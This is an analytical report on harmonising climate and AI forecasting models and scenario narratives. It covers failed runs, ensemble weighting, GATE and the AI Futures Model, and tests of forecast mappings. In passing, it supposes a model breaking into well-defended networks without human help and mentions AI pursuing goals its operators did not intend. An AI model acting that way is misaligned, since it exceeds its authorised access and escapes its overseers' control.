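The models' results differed far more on the cost of policy than on the baselines. Riahi and colleagues measure cost by the average world carbon price from 2010 to 2100, with later prices discounted by 5 percent a year. For the 2.6 target, the price per tonne of carbon dioxide is about $9 in the SSP1 marker, $10 in the SSP2 marker and $25 in the SSP5 marker, a spread of about a factor of three. Within SSP2 alone, where the models share a storyline, a population and an income projection, the price ranges from $10 to $110, a factor of eleven.

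The SSP2 marker is again at the bottom of its range, at $10. The median for similar targets in the previous round of climate assessments was $30, so $10 is an unusually low estimate of the cost in a middle-of-the-road world.

### Runs without a solution

Some cells of the matrix stayed empty. No model could reach 2.6 W/m² from SSP3, and WITCH-GLOBIOM could not reach it from SSP5, although the other models that ran SSP5 could.

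A model can fail to meet a climate target because it has no options left for cutting emissions, because it limits how fast new technology can spread, or because the carbon price rises so high that the equations no longer have a solution. Riahi and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign of higher risk, not as proof that the real world could not meet the target. A solution also doesn't prove that the real world could meet it, since voters might reject a policy that works in every model.

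Every model that ran SSP3 failed to reach the lowest target, whatever its structure, which suggests that the narrative's assumptions of slow technological change, heavy use of fossil fuels and late cooperation are enough to put the target out of reach. Only one model failed in SSP5, so that result depends more on how the model works.

Leaving failed runs out of an average can make a difficult target look cheap. In this invented example, four models estimate the carbon price needed to meet each of two targets.

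| Target | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average of reported prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | $15 | $25 | $35 | $150 | $56 |
| Stricter | $25 | $40 | $60 | No solution | $42 |

The stricter target costs more in every model that can meet it, yet its average cost is lower because the model with the highest costs cannot meet it and is left out. The median is a better summary if the analyst counts the failed run as more expensive than all the others, which gives $30 for the milder target and $50 for the stricter one. This works only if the model failed because the target was too hard, not because of a software fault, so teams need to publish their failures along with the reasons.

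### Two thousand scenarios nobody planned as a set

Most climate scenarios don't come from one coordinated exercise. For the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), modelling teams submitted 2,266 scenarios to a shared database over 22 months (Kikstra, 2022, *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*). The teams had made these scenarios for many different purposes. Most of the scenarios used SSP2, and an IPCC workshop in 2023 recommended a wider variety.

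The IPCC vetted the scenarios that reported global data. Vetting largely means checking a scenario's account of the recent past and near future against observations. The IAM Consortium, an association of modelling teams, now publishes vetting criteria. One criterion flags a scenario if its coal production doesn't match historical figures, because a model with that error probably also misestimates the effort needed to reach net-zero emissions. The criteria allow some leeway for uncertain data. For 2020, when the pandemic disrupted emissions, a scenario can match either that year's value or the average for 2018 to 2022.

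Vetting can remove a scenario that gets the past wrong, but it can't correct for one team submitting thirty versions of the same idea. If analysts then take the median of all the scenarios, that idea counts thirty times. The IPCC used to handle such cases one at a time. For its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, it left 13 scenarios from one group out of its emissions statistics because their emissions hardly differed, but used them elsewhere.

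In 2026, Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, proposed a general rule. Each scenario gets a weight,

weight = relevance × quality / similarity.

Relevance and quality run from 0 to 1. An analyst studying ways to limit warming to 1.5 °C might give a relevance of 1 to scenarios that meet that limit and 0 to the rest. Quality can depend on how well a scenario matches observations. Similarity is 1 for a scenario unlike any other and rises with the number of scenarios close to it. If three scenarios are near copies and each has a similarity of 3, together they count as one scenario.

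To calculate similarity, Beath and colleagues started from 15 variables in four groups: emissions, the economy, energy, and methods of cutting emissions. Some variables largely repeat others, so the main results use only eight of the 15. The scenarios with the lowest weights came from the most common models or projects, often both. Among the scenarios that exceed 1.5 °C by a wide margin and later return to it, the five with the lowest weights were all MESSAGE runs that differed only in their carbon budgets, in steps of 50 billion tonnes.

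Weighting by similarity made the collection slightly more balanced. Beath and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of the models' shares of the total, so a few large shares give a high figure. For the 97 scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, concentration fell by 8 to 9 percent for models and 11 percent for projects.

Weighting barely changed most results, but in the same 97 scenarios it moved the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. A small change in the weights can move this median a long way because only 50 of the 97 scenarios reach net zero this century. If the other 47 count as later, the unweighted median is the 49th scenario in order, the second-latest of those 50. Among the 50 alone, the median moved by only three years, from 2071 to 2068. Weighting also made the median for all 97 more sensitive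 to the removal of a single model or project.

The rule can also penalise useful agreement. If two models with different structures give nearly the same answer, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two runs of one model, but a formula based only on results treats both pairs as repetition. The rule also gives more weight to unusual scenarios, including those that are unusual because they are barely realistic. Beath and colleagues warn that teams might produce such scenarios to gain weight, and that interested parties could choose weights that favour their preferred story. They want analysts to publish and justify their weights.

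Weighting also can't make up for failed runs. The SSP3 runs that failed to reach 2.6 W/m² produced no emissions pathway to weight, so statistics for the lowest targets leave out the runs in which those targets were hardest to meet.

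## Aligning AI timeline and economic models to one narrative

The climate teams could run one storyline through six models because all six calculate similar results, such as energy use and emissions, from similar inputs. AI timeline and economic models overlap much less, since some forecast milestones and others forecast productivity. Before running several of them on one narrative, an analyst has to find out what each model calculates and which inputs it requires.

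### How four of the models work

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the simplest of the four and now mostly of historical interest. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by roughly

share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years. He uses figures of 4.6 percent for the share of tasks affected and 27 percent for the saving on labour. Multiplying these gives 1.24 percent, which is higher than his estimate because labour is only part of what a task costs. His total implies that labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost. The saving on the whole cost is then 15.4 percent, and 0.046 × 0.154 gives 0.71 percent. The calculation doesn't cover when AI gains its abilities or who pays for the computing power.

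Three OECD economists, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, extended this approach in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). For each industry, they combine the share of work exposed to AI, the likely rate of adoption over ten years, and the gains found in experiments where people use AI for a task. They then use a model of trade between industries to estimate the national gain. Uneven gains lower the total, because the industries that AI barely helps take up a growing share of spending. Their main estimates are that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07.

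Epoch AI's GATE calculates the share of tasks instead of assuming it. *GATE* (2025), the paper behind the model, describes a loop in three parts. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, and automation raises output, some of which goes back into chips and research. The central equation links compute to automation:

share of tasks AI can do = 0.10 + 0.90 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀).

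C is the effective compute behind the best AI system, adjusted for letting it run longer on hard tasks. T is the amount needed to do every task, and C₀ is the amount above which AI can do more than the initial 10 percent of tasks. By default, T is 10^36.5 operations and C₀ is about six powers of ten lower, so each tenfold increase beyond C₀ adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. A system at 10^33.5 could do about 55 percent of tasks.

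In GATE, an imaginary planner who knows the future chooses investment to maximize households' consumption over time. GATE also treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit output, however many "digital workers" do the rest.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers AI research inside a leading company. It starts from METR's trend in task length and a judgement about how long a task AI must handle before it can replace the company's programmers. It then adds "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. Software efficiency, S, then improves according to

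growth rate of S = research effort / S^β,

where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Better software produces more capable AI, which has better taste and so increases research effort. Suppose taste rises in proportion to S^m while the company's supply of chips stays fixed. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, each doubling of S takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". If m is smaller than β, progress slows until the company gets more chips.

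The table shows what each model does with the main elements of an AI narrative.

| Element | GATE | AI Futures Model | OECD economists | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Output | Input | Absent | Absent |
| Automation of AI research | Absent | Output | Absent | Absent |
| Speed of adoption | Absent | Absent | Input | Input |
| Share of the economy's tasks affected | Output | Absent | Input | Input |
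| Policy | Optional input | No input of its own | No input of its own | No input of its own |
| Productivity or growth | Output | Absent | Output | Output |

GATE's policy inputs include taxes on hardware, caps on large training runs, and a setting for how much investors ignore the wider benefits of research. In the AI Futures Model, a user could represent a government slowdown only indirectly, for example by entering slower growth in computing power.

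### When one model's input is another's result

Suppose a narrative specifies that computing power for AI triples every year. Users of the AI Futures Model can enter that directly. In GATE, the planner decides how much computing power to buy and may choose a different growth rate. An analyst can force the planner to follow the narrative, but the results then no longer reflect GATE's central assumption that the economy invests as much in AI as is worthwhile.

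Growth poses a similar problem. Climate teams adjusted their models to match shared income projections, but they used income mostly as a step toward estimating emissions. An AI team could adjust GATE to match a shared growth projection in the same way, but that would fix in advance the result that forecasters disagree about.

Conversely, the AI Futures Model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. It gave a 43 percent chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this by hand to 60 percent, partly to account for the missing automation. GATE calculates some of this effect, because its simulated economy spends more on chips as it grows. An analyst who fed GATE's projections of computing power into the AI Futures Model and kept Lifland's adjustment would count part of the effect twice.

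Two models can also use the same phrase for different quantities. In GATE, AI can already do 10 percent of tasks at the start of 2025, more than twice the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu expects firms to automate in a decade. GATE's figure is a calibration value that Epoch AI chose partly so that the model would reproduce the world's actual spending on computing. Acemoglu's figure is the share of tasks that he expects firms to automate because doing so is profitable. Setting both to 4.6 percent would make the models look harmonised but disturb GATE's calibration.

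Summaries of models can misdescribe them. The AI Futures Project describes both *GATE* and Davidson's takeoff model as splitting AI research into tasks that AI gradually automates. In *GATE*, however, progress in chips and algorithms depends only on total research spending. Epoch AI chose this to avoid tracking how much of the research people or AI systems do. A modeller who relied on the summary would look in *GATE* for a setting that controls the automation of AI research, and there isn't one.

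Even the defaults in the original GATE paper need checking, because its table puts the maximum improvement in algorithms at a factor of 10,000, while the explanation below the table gives 100,000. Two teams could therefore each claim to have used GATE's defaults and get different results.

### Translating "capability continues, adoption is slow"

The UK set lacks a narrative in which AI keeps improving at its present pace until 2030 while slow reorganisation and worries about liability limit its use. The table shows how to enter this narrative in each model and what the text doesn't specify.

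| Model | Capability continues | Adoption is slow | Left to the modeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Steady doubling of task length | Nothing to enter | The doubling time; the task length that automates coding; how fast taste improves; whether automated research may speed progress up |
| GATE | Default automation curve, with a fixed path for computing power | An added ceiling on the share of tasks firms automate | The height of the ceiling and how fast it rises; who pays for the computing power; whether displaced workers find other tasks |
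| OECD economists | More exposed work and larger gains per task | A low adoption rate | How much more work is exposed; the size of the gains; which past technology adoption resembles; how industries differ |
| Acemoglu | More exposed tasks and a larger saving | A low share of exposed tasks automated | The exposed share; the saving; how much of the low share is due to cost |

The phrase "present pace" alone allows a wide range of forecasts. Kokotajlo thinks task length doubles every four months, while Hobbs and colleagues used seven months for their version of continued progress. From the start of 2026 to mid-2030, the faster rate produces about 13.5 doublings and the slower one 7.7, so the final task lengths differ by a factor of about 55.

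The word "continues" also conflicts with the logic of the AI Futures Model, in which progress tends to speed up as AI takes over coding and then research. A modeller can keep the inputs growing at their present rates and let capability accelerate, but the run may then fit a different narrative. The modeller can instead keep capability growing steadily by slowing the growth of computing power just enough to cancel the effect of automated research, but the narrative gives no reason for that slowdown.

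Smaller judgements also move the dates. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80 percent success to replace programmers. In April 2026, he cut that to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had performed impressively. With task length doubling every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. A modelling team could make the same change and still follow the narrative exactly.

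Adoption is the hard part of the narrative to represent in GATE. The planner uses AI for a task as soon as AI can do it and doing so is economically worthwhile, so the model leaves out liability and office politics. Widening the "FLOP gap", the distance between C₀ and T, would not reproduce their effect, although *GATE* recommends a larger gap for gradual automation. If T stays the same, a larger gap makes automation start at a lower level of compute. With the gap at the top of the recommended range, a system at 10^33.5 could do 69 percent of tasks instead of 55 percent. Raising T would delay automation, but only by making AI less capable, which contradicts the first half of the narrative.

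A cap on the share of tasks that firms automate would match the text better, but the model would have to be changed to include one. The cap would also weaken the planner's reason to invest. If firms will automate only a fifth of tasks, a planner who foresees this would gain little by paying for a training run that lets AI do half of them. Progress in capability would then slow, which would again contradict the narrative.

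That contradiction is useful because it shows that the narrative should explain who keeps paying for larger training runs while few firms use the results. Governments might pay for military reasons, or investors might pay because they expect adoption to arrive in the 2030s. Either explanation would justify a modeller in fixing the path of computing power, but the two would lead to different stories after 2030.

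The task-based models are easier to align with the narrative because adoption is one of their inputs, but their adoption figures still don't quite match it. If AI becomes better and cheaper, firms should find more than Acemoglu's 23 percent of exposed tasks worth automating, even if they reorganise slowly. A modeller who leaves the share at 23 percent is assuming that institutional delays cancel the effect of the improvement.

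### The task-based calculation under two narratives

The next table applies Acemoglu's formula to two narratives with the same AI capabilities. The first column shows his published values and what they imply. The slow-adoption column keeps the 23 percent from the first column, but all other exposed shares, adoption rates and savings in the two narrative columns are illustrative. All three columns cover ten years.

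| | Acemoglu | Capability continues, slow adoption | Capability continues, quick adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Exposed tasks that firms automate | 23% | 23% | 70% |
| Share of all tasks affected | 4.6% | 11.5% | 35% |
| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Saving on total cost | 15.4% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.71% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
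| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

Better AI raises Acemoglu's result to 3.7 times its original size, even though firms automate the same fraction of exposed tasks. Quick adoption then triples that figure. The slow-adoption figure is near the bottom of the OECD economists' range, and the quick-adoption figure is above the top. Because the inputs are invented, this shows only that the values are not outlandish.

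The quick-adoption column probably overstates the gain, because firms are likely to start with the tasks where AI saves the most labour. If automating 70 percent of exposed tasks lowers the average labour saving from 40 to 30 percent, the ten-year gain falls from 8.0 to 6.0 percent.

No choice of values lets Acemoglu's task-based formula match GATE's fastest scenario, so the formula cannot represent a narrative of explosive growth. If AI did every task and eliminated all labour costs, which are 57 percent of the total, the same output would cost 43 percent as much. Productivity would then be 2.3 times as high after ten years, a rise of about 9 percent a year. GATE can produce growth of 30 percent a year because its digital workers multiply as the economy invests in more chips.

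The models also disagree when they assume AI does the same share of tasks. In GATE, if AI does 11.5 percent of tasks, with unlimited digital workers for those tasks and a fixed stock of other capital, output under the default settings is 13 percent higher than in an economy where people do everything. It is 22 percent higher if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Acemoglu's formula gave 2.6 percent for the same share.

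Part of the gap comes from the size of the saving, since unlimited digital workers cost nothing extra. If AI eliminates the whole labour cost of those tasks, Acemoglu's formula gives 6.6 percent. Most of the rest arises because GATE's economy does far more of the tasks that become cheap, whereas Acemoglu's formula counts only the saving on the amount of work people do today. Two teams that agreed on a share of 11.5 percent would still publish very different gains, so a shared narrative has to specify the saving as well as the share.

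### AI inside the climate narratives

The five SSPs give AI hardly any role. In a 2024 commentary in the journal *One Earth*, Carlsen and colleagues argued that this should change. According to a summary by SEI, Carlsen's institute, AI could affect every driver in the SSPs, from population to technology, and is advancing so fast that it could soon make today's scenarios obsolete.

Fan, Wilson and colleagues, including Carlsen, later filled part of the gap in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2025). They found that even digital technology in general gets only a brief mention, in SSP5. They measured digital transformation with a United Nations index of internet infrastructure, education and online public services. Using data for 62 countries from 2003 to 2020, they estimated how the index depends on income per person, research spending and population, then projected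 it to 2050 under each SSP.

Digital transformation advances most in SSP5 and least in SSP3. By 2050, between 5 and 45 percent of the population in the 62 countries live in places with relatively low levels, meaning below the median of all values projected for 2020 to 2050. The share is highest in SSP3. In SSP2, sub-Saharan Africa reaches North America's 2020 level only in 2085, and even this may be optimistic, since the only two countries representing the region are relatively rich.

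These projections are a poor guide to AI. The data stop in 2020, before generative AI came into wide use, and the method projects historical relationships smoothly into the future. The treatment of population also produces odd rankings. South Asia ranks sixth among twelve regions in SSP3 but only tenth in SSP5, mainly because its population grows more slowly in SSP5.

A more basic problem is that Fan and colleagues calculate digital transformation from income, while GATE calculates income from AI. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that digital technology both drives growth and results from it, but they took the SSPs as given, so their model couldn't show AI doubling a country's income. They suggest that a breakthrough to AGI might disrupt the economy enough to require a new set of scenarios.

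The preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026) instead starts with narratives about AI and turns them into inputs for TIAM, a world energy model. Seventeen experts from universities, technology companies and other organisations took part. The researchers interviewed most of them about how AI could affect the climate, including the best and worst cases for 2050, and twelve joined workshops and surveys.

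The survey produced a low, a median and a high value for each input, at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. The median estimate for AI's electricity use in 2040 was about 3,200 terawatt-hours, or 10.4 percent of the world's total in 2024. The low and high values were 3.2 and 26.9 percent. The table shows how four of the inputs for 2040 differ between the narratives.

| Input for 2040 | AI Race | AI Flop | Climate-misaligned AI | Climate-aligned AI |
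|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's electricity use, relative to the world total in 2024 | 26.9% | 3.2% | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| Change in the cost of renewables | −40.2% | −1.7% | −1.7% | −40.2% |
| Change in the efficiency of fossil fuel extraction | +55.3% | +5.2% | +11.0% | +5.2% |
| Change in demand for passenger transport | +80.7% | None | +80.7% | −16.3% |

This is a good model for translating AI narratives, because readers can see which number stands for which part of the story and replace any they disagree with. The inputs are far apart by design, so the "divergent" emissions in the title are partly a result of choosing extreme values. AI Race uses the high value for all four inputs in the table, which makes it less likely than any one of those 80th-percentile values alone.

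As in the UK set, comparing two narratives doesn't isolate one cause. AI Race and Climate-misaligned AI, for example, have the same electricity use and transport demand but differ in fossil fuel extraction, the power sources that supply AI and the cost of renewables.

### Comparisons between AI models

A search on 7 October 2026 found no published study that ran several AI models on the same narrative. The emissions preprint runs four AI narratives through one energy model, so it can't show how much the results depend on that model's structure.

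The closest comparisons concern the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares a simpler model with it and concludes that the original's results are fairly robust to simplification. The date in METR's model depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how fast automation proceeds. METR also names two larger uncertainties in timelines generally: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into the automation of real tasks. Both models would be wrong if they handled either badly, so their agreement is only modest evidence for the date.

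*TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to harmonising an input. It measures how much better AI systems get at choosing experiments as their general capability rises, and applies the results to two models. Takeoff speed in the AI Futures Model is highly sensitive to this rate. In the second model, more capable AI had sped up research only by getting more work out of each unit of computing power spent on running AI. *TasteVal* adds another route, in which choosing experiments better yields more progress from each one. The shared measurement replaces a guess in both models, but it covers only one parameter, and each team still makes its own assumptions about the rest of the future.

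In 2025, Epoch AI described such work as neglected. *GATE* lists a repository of models of AI and comparisons of their past and future predictions among the public goods that the economics of AI lacks. Sarma and colleagues recommend that influential models undergo stress tests comparable to those in climate modelling, run by institutions independent of the companies whose future the models predict.

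A first comparison would cost little, because GATE and the AI Futures Model have public websites where anyone can change the settings, and Acemoglu's formula fits in a spreadsheet. The organisers could fix the growth of computing power and the speed of adoption, and let each model produce its own economic growth and milestone dates. Each team would publish the judgements it made where the narrative gave no details, and any setting it had to override. At least two teams should translate the narrative for the same model without consulting each other, because the difference between their results would show how much of the spread comes from interpreting the narrative differently.

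## Testing a mapping and deciding when it has expired

Two scorers can agree on every forecast and still produce a useless mapping, so an analyst also needs tests that don't depend on their agreement. One test is the share of forecasts that fit no narrative. Suppose 40 forecasts divide into 22 that match a narrative, 6 that match none, and 12 that leave a defining axis blank. Nobody can tell whether those 12 fit, so the share that fits no narrative is 6 out of 28, or 21 percent. Dividing by all 40 would give 15 percent, which overstates how well the narratives cover the forecasts.

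A high share of unmatched forecasts may mean that the set lacks a narrative, but a share of zero is also suspicious because scorers may have forced some matches.

### Removing one axis

An analyst can test how stable the assignments are by deleting one axis, repeating the assignments and counting how many change. A stable assignment can still be wrong, because the nearest-profile rule wrongly puts the earlier invented forecast of continued progress and slow adoption in Slow Burn whichever of the six UK axes the analyst deletes.

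The rule that requires a match on capability and adoption puts the same forecast in "none of these". Deleting capability moves it to Slow Burn, deleting adoption moves it to Augmented Growth, and deleting any other axis changes nothing. This result is better because the assignment depends only on the two axes that the analyst chose as decisive. If deleting global cooperation moved many growth forecasts to a different narrative, the analyst would need to reconsider the rule.

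### How much variation the narratives account for

If a mapping is informative, forecasts in the same narrative should resemble each other more than forecasts in different ones. Suppose three forecasts in one narrative date AGI to 2028, 2029 and 2030, and three in another date it to 2040, 2042 and 2050. The average date is 2029 in the first narrative, 2044 in the second, and 2036.5 across all six forecasts.

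For the variation between narratives, replace each date with its narrative's average and add up the squared distances from 2036.5. Both averages are 7.5 years away, so the total is 6 × 7.5² = 337.5. For the variation within narratives, add up each date's squared distance from its own narrative's average. This gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for the first narrative and 16 + 4 + 36 = 56 for the second, or 58 in all. Then

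share between narratives = 337.5 / (337.5 + 58) ≈ 0.85.

The narratives account for 85 percent of the variation in forecast dates. If the scorers assigned the forecasts without seeing their dates, using other assumptions such as whether today's methods are enough for AGI, this suggests that people who share those assumptions also expect similar dates. But if the dates helped decide the assignments, the figure isn't evidence of that, because the scorers would have grouped the forecasts partly by date and then found that the groups have different dates.

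Sorting forecasts into groups by date accounts for a large share of the variation in dates even when the dates form no natural groups. For example, the dates 2028, 2032, 2036, 2040, 2044 and 2048 are evenly spaced, but splitting them in half gives averages of 2032 and 2044, and the split accounts for 77 percent of the variation.

Dates can also affect the scores unnoticed. The UK capability axis describes 2030, so a scorer may give a forecast of AGI in 2028 a high capability score because of the date alone. The analyst then has to test the mapping on something else, such as economic growth. Unemployment won't work, because labour displacement is one of the axes. If the analyst wants to test the mapping on AGI dates, someone should black them out before the scorers read the forecasts, and the scorers should use only assumptions that don't imply a date.

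Even without circularity, a small sample can produce a high share by chance. There are ten ways to divide six forecasts into two groups of three, and the division in the first example gives the highest share of all ten. Random sorting would therefore reach 85 percent one time in ten. The share also tends to rise with the number of narratives, and it reaches 100 percent when every forecast has its own narrative. An analyst can allow for both problems by shuffling the assignments many times and reporting how often the shuffled versions give a share at least as high as the real one.

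The economists' survey avoids the circularity because Karger and colleagues described only AI's capabilities and then asked about the economy. A chart in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' median forecasts of US labour force participation in 2050 as 59.2 percent under slow progress, 57.0 under moderate and 55.0 under rapid. The slow and rapid medians differ by 4.2 points, much less than the 15.5 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles under rapid progress (45.5 to 61.0 percent).

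If the forecasts under each narrative form a bell curve of that width, and the economists' average probabilities serve as weights, the narratives account for only about 5 percent of the variation. This is a rough figure. Much of the remaining variation is the economists' own uncertainty, which no set of narratives could remove.

The growth forecasts show the same pattern. For around 2050, Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports median forecasts from economists of 2 percent under slow progress, 2.8 percent under moderate and 3.5 percent under rapid, a spread of 1.5 percentage points. The AI professionals' median under rapid progress is 5.3 percent, 1.8 points above the economists'. Knowing which group made a growth forecast is therefore about as useful as knowing which narrative it assumed.

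### False agreement

Two forecasts can fit the same narrative but rest on incompatible reasons. Suppose Dana and Erik each give a 70 percent chance that AI progress will have slowed by 2030, so a scorer places both in Slow Burn. Dana thinks today's methods will soon stop producing better systems, while Erik thinks those methods will work so well that frightened developers or governments will halt training.

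In 2027, a new model breaks into well-defended computer networks without human help. Dana has reason to doubt that the methods are running out and lowers her estimate to 40 percent. Erik thinks a halt has become more likely and raises his to 85 percent. An analyst who follows only their average sees it fall from 70 to 62.5 percent and may conclude that the news hardly mattered.

To catch this, the scorer should record the cause each forecaster gives for a defining assumption, some evidence that would change the forecast, and the direction of the change. If the same evidence moves two forecasts in opposite directions, they need separate entries even though their scores are identical. The UK's Slow Burn already combines several causes, including shortages of computing power and the limits of current AI designs. A large new supply of chips would remove the first cause but not the second.

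### What changed between the two UK sets

Even a mapping that passes these tests can go out of date. The Government Office for Science prepared its first set of scenarios for a summit in November 2023 and warned that parts of it might soon become dated. It published the set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

In its new edition, the Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task AI could complete with 50% success rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. But an annex to the same edition gives a doubling time of about seven months, so even a new set of scenarios can contain evidence of different ages.

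Another annex lists the most similar old narrative for each new one. The table adds both editions' scores on the five axes they share, using the 2026 axis names.

| 2023 narrative | 2026 narrative | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
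| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The annex leaves out some of these changes, such as the lower capability and security scores for Transformation Economy. It also lists Slow Burn's new distribution score as 2, while the narrative lists it as 3.

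Each edition scores narratives against what seemed plausible for 2030 when it was written, so an analyst can't read the arrows as absolute rises and falls. The office lowered the capability score of the "Wild West" narrative from 3 to 1 to show that the narrative now represents a slowdown, but the AI systems in the new version may still be more capable than those in the old one.

Old assignments don't always transfer to the named successor either. For example, a forecast that matched Knife's Edge exactly in the first set is 6 points from Take-Off on the raw scores but only 3 from Transformation Economy. Requiring a match on capability would still put it in Take-Off, but would change its security score from 4 to 1. The office says the old narrative already covered the risk of AI pursuing goals its operators didn't intend, so the new score is partly a correction, but the forecaster may still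 have meant the 4.

An old score on the use axis also covered labour displacement, which now has its own axis, so splitting the score requires rereading the forecast.

### The "slow" narrative in late 2026

The slow narrative that Murphy and colleagues gave their expert panel in 2025 describes AI at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* reproduces the full wording. The table compares the abilities described in the narrative with those of AI systems in 2026. "Not measurable" means the wording gives no usable test.

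| Ability by the end of 2030 | Late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edits text, and cleans and analyses data for researchers | Met | Ordinary AI tools do this |
| Drafts emails, collates news and fills an online grocery cart | Met | Ordinary AI tools do this |
| Does repetitive precision work in advanced factories | Met | Robots already handled silicon wafers in chip factories |
| Does half of freelance software jobs that take about eight hours | Probably met | AI passed this length on METR's tasks, though freelance work may be messier |
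| Makes coffee and loads dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Probably unmet | Metaculus forecasters expected comparable robots only in mid-2032 |
| Reviews literature on almost any topic like a capable PhD student | Not measurable | No standard for the student or the topics |
| Resolves most customer complaints | Not measurable | Companies count "resolved" differently |
| Writes respectable short stories | Not measurable | A matter of taste |
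| Makes a song that listeners rate equal to a major label's | Not measurable | Depends on which song and which listeners |
| Matches a competent assistant on well-scoped tasks of up to an hour | Not measurable | "Well-scoped" could cover almost any short task |
| Books a family holiday that feels like a good travel agent's work | Not measurable | A matter of taste |

The software entry is also only "probably" met because a 50 percent success rate is ambiguous. It could mean that AI reliably completes half of the jobs, or that it completes every job half the time. Only the first would count, because the narrative requires roughly professional reliability.

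Short summaries of the narrative are easier to satisfy than the full version. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes robots unloading dishwashers in some homes but leaves out the conditions on cost and reliability, so a few expensive demonstrations would satisfy that summary.

The narrative also sets three limits on AI. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories, novels written by AI need heavy rewriting, and no car can drive itself everywhere without help. The narrative would still hold if AI gained an ability early, but not if it passed one of these limits. The limit on science seems the most likely to be passed, since the UK office reports that AI already surpasses experts in some fields, but the narrative doesn't specify how many breakthroughs would count as passing it.

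The narrative's meaning has therefore changed, although it has not been proved wrong. In 2025, someone who chose "slow" could expect five years of modest progress. By late 2026, AI has reached most of the abilities that anyone can check, and the main one left is housework. Choosing "slow" now comes closer to forecasting a halt, so an analyst shouldn't treat probabilities from the two years as answers to the same question.

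### When developers slow down on purpose

In 2026, AI developers paused some training and withheld some models because of safety concerns. No narrative in the UK set includes a slowdown for this reason. Progress slows in Slow Burn because of limits on computing power, data and current AI designs, and it slows in Open Frontier because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In all five narratives, the office assumes that neither regulation nor public backlash prevents the events it describes.

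The office already knew about the idea of a pause. Its 2023 report mentions the open letter from March of that year, in which AI experts and entrepreneurs called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Withheld releases fit the UK set better. In Take-Off, the US government uses the best systems first, its closest allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. But these delays happen during an arms race in which people dismiss safety concerns. A developer that withholds a model because it did poorly on safety tests does so for nearly the opposite reason.

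Other scenario sets accommodate a deliberate slowdown more easily. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, progress slows after a major AI incident, and *AI 2027* has an ending in which the race slows down. The expert panel's three narratives don't specify why progress is fast or slow, so a long pause would count as slow progress.

A short pause wouldn't change most assignments. In the OECD set, the task length for mid-2030 is 12 times as long under continued progress as under slowed progress. With task length doubling every seven months, a complete halt would have to last about 25 months to make that much difference.

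Even after a halt that long, Slow Burn would be a misleading match. If today's methods have reached their limits, progress can't resume until someone finds better ones, but developers who paused by choice can start again whenever they like, using methods that still work.

Deliberate slowdowns also complicate the order in which the office builds its narratives. The office starts with three paths for capability and varies the other axes, such as security, within each path. But if a dangerous incident leads developers to stop training, security determines capability. The narrative then has to describe a sequence, such as fast progress, an incident, a pause, and either an agreement or a restart.

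A forecast can help prevent what it predicts. Suppose someone forecasts Take-Off by 2029 unless developers stop, and developers read the forecast and stop. The forecast has not failed, because it predicted Take-Off only if developers continued. An analyst can give the forecaster credit for that condition only if the record included it before developers stopped.

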